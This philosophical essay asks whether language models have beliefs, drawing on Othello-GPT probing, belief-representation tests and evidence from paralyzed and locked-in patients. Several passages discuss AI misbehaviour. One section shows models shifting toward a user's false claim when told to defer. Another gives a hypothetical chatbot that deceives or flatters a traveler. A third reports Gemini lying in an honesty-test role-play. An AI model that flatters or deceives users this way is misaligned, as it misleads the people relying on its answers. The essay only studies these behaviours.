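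Nobody could build a complete table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but as sequences get longer, even the sensible ones soon become too numerous to store. A real model therefore has to compute most of its replies, though it might do so by shallow tricks. Block describes an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. The program ranked "father" above "everybody," so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," it might ask what else came to mind about their father. To find out whether a model is doing something better than this, we have to know how it gets its answers.

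### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to find out used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start full.

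After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, down from about 93 percent before training. To check that the network had not memorized the games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

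The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the model's activations. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that receives only these activations and learns to predict some fact from them, in this case whether a given square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the squares. Probes of the same kind were wrong about 26 percent of the time when trained on the activations of an untrained network. Even that 26 percent error rate is better than chance, because random arithmetic preserves some trace of the moves.

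A successful probe doesn't prove that the network keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from them. The poor results from the untrained network make this less likely, but a causal intervention tests it better. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, without changing the list of moves. Changing a square changes which moves are legal. If the network uses the information the probe found, its predictions should fit the altered board, even though the moves it received lead to the original one.

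The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. It also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, which can't have appeared in the network's training data. The researchers had to repeat the change at several layers. After a change at only one layer, the next layer could still compute the disc's true color from the earlier moves and tended to restore it.

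In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Li and colleagues had described the network's representation of the board in the wrong terms. The simplest probes had been wrong about at least 20 percent of squares when used to distinguish black from white. When Nanda and colleagues trained them to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, their accuracy reached 99.6 percent. The network seems to represent "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white." Stich raised a similar difficulty about what a dog thinks a bone is, but here researchers found a better description of the content by experiment.

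The network does not always rely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions as it should.

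Larger models can learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered features of the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. GPT-3 also had some grasp of spatial structure. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a test in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed it grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position. After seeing examples only from the north and east, it could label positions in the south and west.

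So Othello-GPT has states that track the position, can be wrong about it, and help to produce its output. That is a good part of what representationalists mean by belief. But another network could track the same board and produce quite different output. Li and colleagues trained one on games between expert players, and its predictions depended on many squares that have nothing to do with whether a move is legal. A network trained to list only illegal moves would need to track the board just as well. Something besides the board has to determine what the network does with it, as a person's desires determine what she does with her beliefs. In these small networks we know what the training rewarded, so we can at least say what plays that role.

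### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

The only board position Othello-GPT represents is the current one in the game. A language model also has to deal with novels, jokes and lies. To continue *Anna Karenina*, it has to keep track of who is on the train, but it needn't believe that anyone is actually on a train. If we find a state in such a model that stands for "Anna is at the station," we still don't know whether the model believes it.

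In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look inside the model for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They do this because the usual ways of measuring belief from behavior don't work well for language models. To test whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and we don't know that it would want one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a state as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

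- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state should mostly be true, on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the readings should be logically consistent and should survive rephrasing. If a model counts "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should count "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true as well.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects.
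- **Use:** the model should use the state in producing its output, in the way that a believer uses beliefs.

A probe can accurately separate true sentences from false ones without detecting truth itself. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did this very well. Levinstein and Herrmann then added sentences with "not" in them, such as "Paris is not the capital of France." On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which is about chance. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. It could be any of many properties, because sentences that researchers are sure are true are usually also easy to verify online and widely believed.

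Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't count it as both even and odd. Still, sorting statements by whether most Westerners believe them could also produce a fairly coherent set of answers, so coherence doesn't identify belief by itself either.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation with one that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it then chooses the newspaper, that state was probably functioning as a belief. Othello-GPT passed a similar test.

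Uniformity seems less essential to belief than the other criteria. A person's brain might store beliefs about faces quite differently from beliefs about prices, and we would still say she had both. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion mainly because a state that varied from topic to topic would be of little use to researchers trying to learn what a model believes. They allow that a model without a uniform state could still, in some sense, have beliefs.

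### The tests of 2026

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained simple probes on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and on the activations that pass from layer to layer. The large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since pushing the activations in the direction a probe had found reliably changed what the models did. When the probes were trained on varied material, the same direction worked across subjects. This is progress on uniformity, because earlier work had found different directions even for positive and negative statements about cities.

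Coherence was only moderate. That matters to anyone who agrees with Davidson that beliefs come in networks, although people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts of belief, the results support the view that language models have beliefs, but they don't claim that the results would satisfy every account.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set two answers against each other and followed both through a model's reasoning, rather than looking for a general mark of truth. For example, they might tell a model that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital of France. They tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3, each on 300 factual questions and 300 sentences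 containing an ambiguous pronoun.

To see which answer was present at a given point, they copied the activations from that point into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of a sentence like "I'll tell you about x." If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted Paris as present. The score was the share of points where the model's original answer was present minus the share where the rival answer was. A score of 1 would mean only the original answer appeared, and −1 that only the rival did. The median scores for the factual questions were as follows.

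| What the model read before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The wrong answer, mentioned in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

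Just mentioning New York had a small effect, and claiming it was the capital had a much larger one. The claim had a larger effect when it came from an encyclopedia than when it came from Reddit, much as the chimpanzees gave more weight to a stronger clue.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that nobody has a belief that they are unable to change in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can still learn within a conversation, even though the numbers they learned in training stay fixed, and these scores show internal states responding to new claims in that way. The changes don't last into the next conversation, but people also forget things.

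The last row of the table counts against treating the score as a measure of belief. An instruction to defer to the user is no evidence about the capital of France. A person given it might say "New York" to comply, but she would still believe the answer was Paris. Yet in both models the instruction moved the score further toward the wrong answer than the encyclopedia did. The score therefore seems to measure partly what the model is about to say. Friedman and Duede's distinction applies here, since a model might accept an answer for the conversation without taking it to be true.

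Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether these states affect the answer. They took activations from a point where only the losing answer was present and added them repeatedly while the model finished its reasoning. Depending on the model, the task and the answer, this shifted the balance toward the losing answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A shift counted even if the final answer stayed the same. This is good evidence that the states influence the answer, though it doesn't show that they usually decide it.

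In a last test, the models had to report on their own states. Each saw 30 questions labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly an answer had been present in its activations. It then had to label new questions, without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right 39 to 48 percent of the time and Llama 34 to 54 percent, with Llama close to chance on the pronoun sentences. When the researchers inserted activations for the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the text of a factual question, it gave that answer the highest label in 47 percent of cases instead of 17 percent. This suggests at least a limited sensitivity to its own states, since its labels depended partly on those states and not just on the wording, but Davidson asked for much more.

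### When nobody knows the goal

Even when a state does well on all four criteria, we can predict little about what a model will do unless we know its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would write very different things. We also need to know a model's goals to work out its beliefs from what it writes. The experimenters on Ngamba Island knew that their chimpanzees wanted apple, but as Smith and colleagues point out, nobody knows in the same way what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything.

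Suppose a traveler asks a chatbot whether the coast road or the hill road leads to the village, and will take whichever road it names. The chatbot may want her to arrive or to get lost, and it may be 80 percent sure that the coast road is right or 80 percent sure that the hill road is. The table gives the probability, based on the chatbot's beliefs, that each answer gets it what it wants.

| What the model wants | Road it thinks is right (80% sure) | If it says "coast" | If it says "hill" |
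|---|---|---|---|
| The traveler arrives | Coast | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The traveler arrives | Hill | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The traveler gets lost | Coast | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The traveler gets lost | Hill | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model says "coast." This is the better choice in the first row and the last, where both the goals and the beliefs are opposite. If we thought all four combinations equally likely beforehand, these two are still equally likely, and the answer has told us nothing about which road the model believes is right. If we know that it wants the traveler to arrive, only the first row is left, so it believes in the coast road. If we are 95 percent sure of that goal, whichever road it believes in, then we should be 95 percent sure of the belief:

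0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.

In practice, a record of past answers helps. If the chatbot has answered a hundred such questions and sent 99 travelers the right way, it might have been wrong about those 99 roads and wanted the travelers to get lost, but then we'd have to explain why it was so reliably wrong. A system trained mostly on accurate text about roads is much more likely to be right about them. This is one reason to begin with questions whose answers we know, as Herrmann and Levinstein do.

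A more realistic worry is that the model has a third goal that has little to do with the truth. If the traveler asks, "It's the coast road, isn't it?" a model whose only goal is to please her will say yes whatever it believes. A good record on neutral questions doesn't rule this out, because agreeing with people and being right give different answers only when people are wrong.

Smith and colleagues add that a text-only model has no actions apart from what it says. With people, we can often compare words with actions. If a man tells us that the ice on a lake is safe but then walks around the lake instead of crossing it, we trust his actions more than his words. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two pieces of text and no obvious reason to treat one of them as showing what it really thinks.

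Smith and colleagues also show how easily the same kind of false statement can come from different attitudes. In one honesty test, the prompt described Google's Gemini as a secret service agent guarding documents, and the President asked whether they were secure. Gemini assured him that they were, although its instructions implied otherwise, and added descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice. The test counts this as a lie, but it reads more like fiction. When the researchers told models in such scenarios to stop playing a role, the models almost always went back to describing themselves as usual. But when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they think the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about what it was.

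So far this mainly supports the evidential claim. If the chatbot has a goal that we can't discover, it may well have a definite belief about the road that we can't discover either. But if it has no goals at all, on Stalnaker's definitions it has no beliefs, and the problem goes beyond our evidence. Interpretationists face a similar result if two opposite sets of beliefs and goals make equally good sense of everything the model would ever write, because they recognize no further fact that could decide between the two. Representationalists are better placed, because they can say that the state inside the model settles what it believes about the road, provided we can identify that state without first assuming a goal.

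### Text as a field of action

Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text gives a model enough room to act. They ask us to imagine a person who acts only through text, and they see no reason to deny that she has beliefs and desires. That seems right, but we easily credit her with desires because she is human, and we can assume that she would rather have company than insults. The example shows that being limited to text is no barrier to belief, but we can't learn from it what a language model wants.

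Games make the goals clearer. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play the ultimatum game by text. A proposer suggests how to divide some money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A version based on GPT-3 tended to offer more after it had played the responder. The GPT-4 version's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as responder after it had played the proposer. A table of fixed replies to single questions would not show this kind of adjustment.

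The higher offers still have two possible explanations. The model may have come to believe that people refuse low offers, or it may have come to care more about the other player. Removing the second player's power to refuse could help separate these explanations. A model that raised its offer only to avoid refusal should then lower it, while a model that cares about the other player should not. Experimenters can therefore learn about a model's goals and beliefs together by changing one condition at a time, even when all of its moves are text. This is slower than working with a hungry chimpanzee, and a model that had read about the experiment might do what the experimenters expected.

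According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions, without first checking them against any theory of belief. The argument has some force, since we treat people's answers as showing what they think before we have a theory of their goals. But Block's machine would produce the same words. Cappelen and Dever could say that the machine doesn't really answer questions, but then answering must involve more than producing the right text, and we would have to look inside a language model to find out whether it really answers them.

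### Answers that change with the prompt

Shanahan and others have objected that a small change in a question's wording can lead a model to behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a chimpanzee's choice of box depended on whether the experimenter wore a hat, we would doubt that it had any belief about where the apple was.

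Some instability is harmless. People also give different answers when a pollster rewords a question about a subject they have hardly considered. They rarely give up what Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, call core beliefs, the truths on which the rest of their worldview depends. It would be much worse for a model to change its answer about whether the past happened than about the best way to cook rice.

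Goldstein and Levinstein offer two answers to the objection. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, an agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent is writing elsewhere. This answer works well when the conversations have different tasks, but less well when they differ only in the wording of one factual question, because then two agents with the same information would hold opposite beliefs for no good reason.

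The second answer is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different people different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. But then its statements are much weaker evidence of its beliefs, and anyone who accepts this answer can no longer argue, as Cappelen and Dever do, simply from the fact that a model answers questions.

The two answers make different predictions about the model's activations. If rewording a question creates an agent with a different belief, the internal mark of truth should change along with the response. If the model is only fitting its responses to what people want to hear, the mark should stay the same while the response changes. The scores from Gemma and Llama moved with the prompt, which favors the first answer, though the effect of the instruction to defer shows that those scores do not measure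 belief alone. Gemini's two false identities suggest that each answer may be right in some cases. It kept claiming to be Qwen as if it believed it, but stopped claiming to be a secret service agent as soon as someone told it to.

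## Paralyzed and locked-in people: belief without movement

GPT-3 never had a body, so we can't learn from it what happens to beliefs when a thinker loses the power to act. Some people have lost that power, and at least one gave it up on purpose. In the 1940s anesthesiologists began to give surgical patients curare, a South American arrow poison that stops nerves from making muscles contract. Some doctors thought it also dulled the mind. Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* tells how Scott Smith, an anesthesiologist who disliked the idea of paralyzing patients without sedating them, tested this on himself. On January 10, 1946, his colleagues gave him purified curare extract and recorded his brain's electrical activity to confirm that he stayed awake. After he recovered, he described what had happened around him while he couldn't move. He and his colleagues published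 the result in 1947.

A generation earlier, the behaviorist John B. Watson had argued that thinking is mostly silent speech, made up of small movements in the throat and tongue. If he was right, Smith should have stopped thinking until the drug wore off.

Smith seems to have been awake and following events while paralyzed, though he could give his account only once he could speak again. He may instead have formed all his beliefs as he recovered, from sounds his brain had somehow stored, but there is little reason to prefer that explanation. Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes later volunteers who took muscle relaxants while fully conscious and remembered what they had thought at the time. One drug made the body feel profoundly heavy, while another felt just like lying comfortably at rest. One volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die." This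 frightening thought was wrong, and it looks very much like a false belief formed without any movement. Belief therefore doesn't require the ability to move at the time.

### Following commands in a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a traffic accident. People in this state open their eyes, sleep and wake, but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her house at others. Imagining tennis normally activates an area involved in planning movement, and imagining the house activates areas that people use to find their way around. Her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did.

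The activity continued for about thirty seconds, until the researchers told her to rest. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered it automatically, but an automatic response to a single word would probably have faded much sooner.

*Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (Monti et al., 2010) reports that five of 54 patients could do at least one of the same two tasks. When the researchers examined these five again at the bedside, three showed some sign of awareness and two showed none. They also asked one man six yes-or-no questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no." He answered five correctly, and on the last one the scanner picked up almost no activity. His correct answers are better evidence of belief than following a command, because they are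 the answers that someone who knew his family would give.

The largest study of this kind, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), covers 353 adults at six centers. Examiners who did not know the scan results used a standard bedside test to see whether each patient followed spoken commands or spoke intelligibly. Within a week of that test, researchers also gave each patient commands during functional MRI, EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) followed them on at least one of these measures.

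The study also included 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside. Only 43 of them, or 38 percent, also did so on functional MRI or EEG. A patient has to keep up a mental task for minutes to pass these tests, and some who fully understand what they hear can't do that. If the tests missed the same share of the unresponsive patients who could follow commands, about 156 of the 241 could do so. Nobody knows whether the rates are the same, but a negative result is clearly weak evidence that a patient isn't thinking.

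The positive results aren't entirely reliable either. Functional MRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance, and the share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2 percent at one center to 45 percent at another. Bodien and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid false positives, and they suggest that patients' awareness may come and go between tests. One in four is therefore a rough figure, and it may not hold for patients who never reach a specialized center. But the argument about belief doesn't depend on the proportion, because it requires only one person who can answer questions about his family without moving.

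### Spelling with a tone

People with locked-in syndrome are usually fully aware but can move almost nothing except their eyes. The syndrome can follow damage to the pons, a part of the brainstem, or develop late in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024, *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*). In the complete form, the eyes stop moving too, and an observer can't tell whether the person is conscious.

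*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes work with a man in this condition, who was in his thirties and had ALS. At first he had used an eye tracker to communicate. When he could no longer fix his gaze, his family worked out letters from his eye movements, and later a computer did so using electrodes near his eyes. He expected to lose his eye movements too and asked for another way to communicate. The method using electrodes near his eyes stopped working in February 2019. The next month, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in parts of his brain that control movement.

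For nearly three months, the researchers asked him to imagine moving his hands, tongue or feet, but they found no consistent signal from the implant. On day 86 they began turning the firing rate of a few nerve cells into a tone that rose when the cells fired faster, and they asked him to match it to a target. By day 98 he could do this, though nobody knows what he was thinking of when he did it. From day 106 he used the tone to spell. A computer voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he held the tone high for "yes" or low for "no."

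He spelled about one character a minute. He tried on 107 days, and his output was intelligible on 44 of them. The other days don't show that his thinking was confused, because errors in controlling the tone could also have garbled his spelling. In the practice trials just before spelling, he got the tone right 87 percent of the time. If choosing a letter takes five decisions, at that rate he would get all five right only about half the time.

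We can infer a good deal about what he believed from the messages that did come through. On day 462 he said he wanted to come along to a barbecue the next day, so he evidently thought there would be one. Unlike the chimpanzees, he could also say what he wanted. He asked for goulash soup, and for his head to be higher when visitors came, and he told the researchers to "turn on word recognition."

The group's record is a reason for caution. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four completely locked-in patients could answer yes-or-no questions through a device that measured blood oxygen in the brain. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019, after the German Research Foundation investigated and found scientific misconduct, partly over incomplete data. Ujwal Chaudhary and the senior researcher,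 Niels Birbaumer, stood by their results.

The spelling study is harder to doubt. Random yes-or-no answers will be right half the time, but random choices among 30 symbols will almost never spell out a request for goulash soup. The software also logged every session automatically. However, three of the researchers themselves judged which output was intelligible, and the study included only one patient. He may also have kept a trace of muscle control, since his eye movements still differed slightly, on average, between "yes" and "no", though the difference was too small and unreliable for anyone to read his answers from it.

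### New ways to act

In all of these studies, the researchers asked the patient to do something and arranged for it to have an effect. Imagining a game of tennis normally changes nothing outside a person's head, but Monti's patient did it to answer "yes" in a code he had just learned. This was an action in the wider sense, although he didn't move. The researchers learned what he believed by giving him a new way to act, which fits the evidential claim.

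Some researchers have tested patients without giving them a task. *Can she hear me?* (2026) mentions a 2005 study by Nicholas Schiff and colleagues, in which minimally conscious patients' brains responded to speech much as healthy people's do. But a brain can process a sentence without the person believing it. In 2014 Lorina Naci, Owen and colleagues got further by playing a short Alfred Hitchcock film to a man who had been unresponsive for sixteen years. In the film, a small boy carries around a loaded revolver that he thinks is a toy. Activity in the man's frontal and parietal brain areas rose and fell as it did in healthy viewers, apparently with the suspense, and to feel the suspense a viewer has to know that the boy is wrong.

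The man did nothing except watch and listen. Still, the researchers could interpret his brain activity only because healthy viewers had told them how suspenseful each moment was, so their evidence depended on other people's actions.

### Does thought fade when it has no effects?

People might keep their beliefs through an hour of paralysis but lose the ability to think after a year of it. Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, suggested that goal-directed thinking might gradually disappear in completely paralyzed people. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing it if the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. A completely paralyzed person's intentions never have their intended effect, so they might disappear in the same way. The hypothesis fits an old theory that thoughts develop from movements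 and the perception of their results. Birbaumer (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, still uses a version of that theory to explain why attempts to communicate with such patients succeed or fail.

The evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from failed attempts to communicate. Kübler and Birbaumer reviewed 29 people with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases who had trained with a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into some output. Among patients who could still move a little, the degree of paralysis made little difference to how well they did, but none of the completely locked-in patients learned to communicate. The gap between the two groups is still large. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with ALS who could still move his eyes and neck. A computer used his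 brain activity to identify the words he was trying to say with 97.5 percent accuracy, while the completely locked-in man managed one letter a minute.

But failing to control a device is weak evidence that someone has stopped thinking. The disease may have damaged the nerve cells that the electrodes record from, or the patient may sleep at irregular hours or be unable to concentrate on a tone for long. If the researchers had stopped on day 85, the locked-in man would have looked like another case of extinction, but three weeks later he thanked Birbaumer by name.

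Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, including Birbaumer, write in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024) that a single patient could disprove the hypothesis by learning to communicate through such a device only after becoming completely locked in. They then discuss this same man and conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating. They point out that he had been completely paralyzed for only about four months before he learned to control the tone, and that he already knew the spelling system. Both points are fair, but the original hypothesis had no time limit for extinction. If its defenders can always ask for a longer period of paralysis, no case will count against it.

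Other cases also make rapid fading unlikely. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2008) describes a man with late-stage ALS who learned, through a brain–computer interface, to group unfamiliar stimuli as healthy people do, though he was slow to learn new pairings. Monti's patient was about five years past his accident when he answered Monti's questions. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, the median time since injury was 10.7 months for unresponsive patients who followed commands and 4.3 months for those who didn't. This may be partly because patients with healthier brains survive longer, and many of these patients could still move a little. But if thought faded quickly without effects, we would expect those who followed commands to have been injured more recently.

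Even if the hypothesis is true, it explains what sustains belief, not what belief is. People also stop believing things if they go without oxygen, but nobody concludes that breathing is part of belief. And if someone's beliefs fade only after several months without effects, she had beliefs without effects during those months.

### Blocked dispositions

A dispositionalist can accept nearly all of this. Smith remained disposed to talk and move, because curare only blocked the signals from his nerves to his muscles. He resembles Joe, who would go to the fridge for a beer if someone took the bomb away.

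The man with ALS is harder to describe in this way. His disease had destroyed the nerve cells that drive the muscles, and when he imagined moving, the electrodes in his brain picked up nothing consistent. As far as anyone could tell, his brain was not producing a normal command to move that simply failed to reach his hand. He had kept something more general. He wanted people to put gel on his eyes more often, thought they would do it if he told them, and was ready to use any means of telling them that worked, including one he had to learn from scratch.

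If this counts as a disposition to act, then the man's case doesn't refute the careful version of the constitutive claim, that belief requires such a disposition. But the claim is then very permissive, since he could act on his disposition only after brain surgery and twelve days of training with a tone. By a similar standard, a text-only model is disposed to search the web before anyone connects it to a search engine.

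Dispositionalists can reply that the man already had the goal of communicating. While his eyes still worked, he had asked for a new way to communicate, so the implant and the training gave him only the means. When developers train a model to use a search engine, they may be giving it the goal as well. This seems to be a real difference, but to apply it to a language model, we would have to find out what goals the model has.

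Representationalists explain the same facts in the opposite order. They hold that the man could act on his beliefs once he had the means because those beliefs had persisted as inner states. The paralyzed patients don't help us choose between the two theories. They had also all lived ordinary active lives before they were paralyzed. Davidson thought that meaning something by a word requires a history of contact with things, and one could similarly hold that belief requires a history of acting on things.

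### Paralyzed from infancy

Children who have hardly ever been able to move are a better test of that idea. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. In type 1, the most common severe form, weakness appears within the first six months, and untreated children never sit up unaided. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) reviewed the records of 22 untreated children with type 1, aged 3 to 11. Most intelligence tests require a child to speak or handle objects. These children instead saw a pattern with a piece missing and six pieces that might complete it. An examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child signaled "yes" or "no" with an eyebrow, a sound or an eye movement.

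Their median IQ on this test was 120, and none of them scored below 100. The children who could move more did no better (the correlation was 0.02). The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a scale of movement and had no usable speech, yet both had an IQ of 110. Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test, picking the picture that matched a sentence, and their median score was average for their age. These children clearly had many beliefs. For example, a child who signals "yes" at the fourth piece takes that piece to fit the pattern, and she could be wrong about it.

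The children in the study may not be typical of children with the disease. To take part, a child had to be in stable health and have a clear way to say "yes" and "no," and fewer than half of the clinic's 74 patients met all the conditions. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024) describes two children with cognitive problems. But *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* (2026) cites an Italian study in which 81 percent of babies with type 1 had preserved language comprehension at eight months.

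The best evidence that action matters comes from *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 32 toddlers with type 1 who had received the newer drugs for the disease. Their median cognitive score was 85, compared with an average of 100 for all children. Toddlers with better control of their hands had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65) and higher language scores (0.75), whatever their overall strength. Handling objects may help children form concepts. But the disease may also affect the hands and the brain together, and some of the cognitive tasks required reaching. Zappa and colleagues used a test that required no reaching, which may be one reason the children in their study scored so much higher. A toddler who scores 85 is somewhat behind her peers, but she clearly still has beliefs.

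Moving around seems to be even less important than using one's hands. Healthy babies who can crawl are better at finding hidden toys than babies of the same age who can't, but children who have never crawled can also keep track of hidden objects. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, describe three experiments with two-year-olds who had the milder type 2 of the disease. These children could sit and reach, but they had never crawled, walked or driven a wheelchair. In one experiment, they watched someone hide an object under a cup on a tray and then turn the tray halfway round, and they found the object as often as healthy children did. In another, where the object moved out of sight among three hiding places, they did better than healthy children. They were also ahead in using words such as "behind" and "in front of."

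Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that these children learn about space partly by getting other people to move things for them. A child who can't fetch a ball can say that it is behind the chair and see whether her father comes back with it. Speech is then a way of acting on the world, so a history of action needs to include less bodily movement. Perhaps raising an eyebrow is enough, if people respond to it. A text-only chatbot also gets people to do things by producing words, but it can't see the results.

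All of these children could act to some extent. All 22 in the study by Zappa and colleagues could signal "yes" and "no," and 15 of them drove powered wheelchairs with a small joystick or a switch. A child who had never been able to give any signal could not have taken part, so we can't learn from studies like this one whether such a child would have beliefs. If researchers reached her with a scanner or an implant, they would give her a way to act for the first time. She might then tell them what she had believed before, as Smith did when the curare wore off. Until such a child does, it remains open whether belief requires some history of action, or at least some capacity for it.

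## Imagined thinkers that never act

To find out what a child who had never acted believes, researchers would have to give her some way to act. Philosophers avoid this problem by inventing thinkers and saying what goes on in their minds. But people can describe things that could not exist, so we still have to ask whether an invented thinker is possible.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground. They perceive the weather, have beliefs about it and care how it turns out, but their bodies can't produce behavior of any kind. Strawson adds that they aren't even *disposed* to behave. If Watchers are possible, then there can be belief without a disposition to act, which the cases of Joe and the paralyzed patients couldn't establish.

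Strawson prepares for this with ordinary wants that people can do nothing about, since all of a Watcher's wants are of this kind. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with him that such wants are common. We want our team to win while we watch on television, or the weather to be sunny tomorrow. Roughley adds the case of a mother who wants her child to apologize without being told to, so anything she did to bring about the apology would spoil it.

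According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), people who define desire by action have two replies to such examples. They can say that the football fan has only a wish, not a true desire, or that she is still disposed to act because she would do something if she thought it would help. Similarly, someone could say that a Watcher would move into the sun if it had legs.

Strawson's answer to this, which Milligan (2007) defends in *Whimsical Desires*, is that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too if somebody first arranged them into Milligan, but the heap has no disposition to applaud. A paralyzed person is different, because he is already an agent and only his body keeps him from acting.

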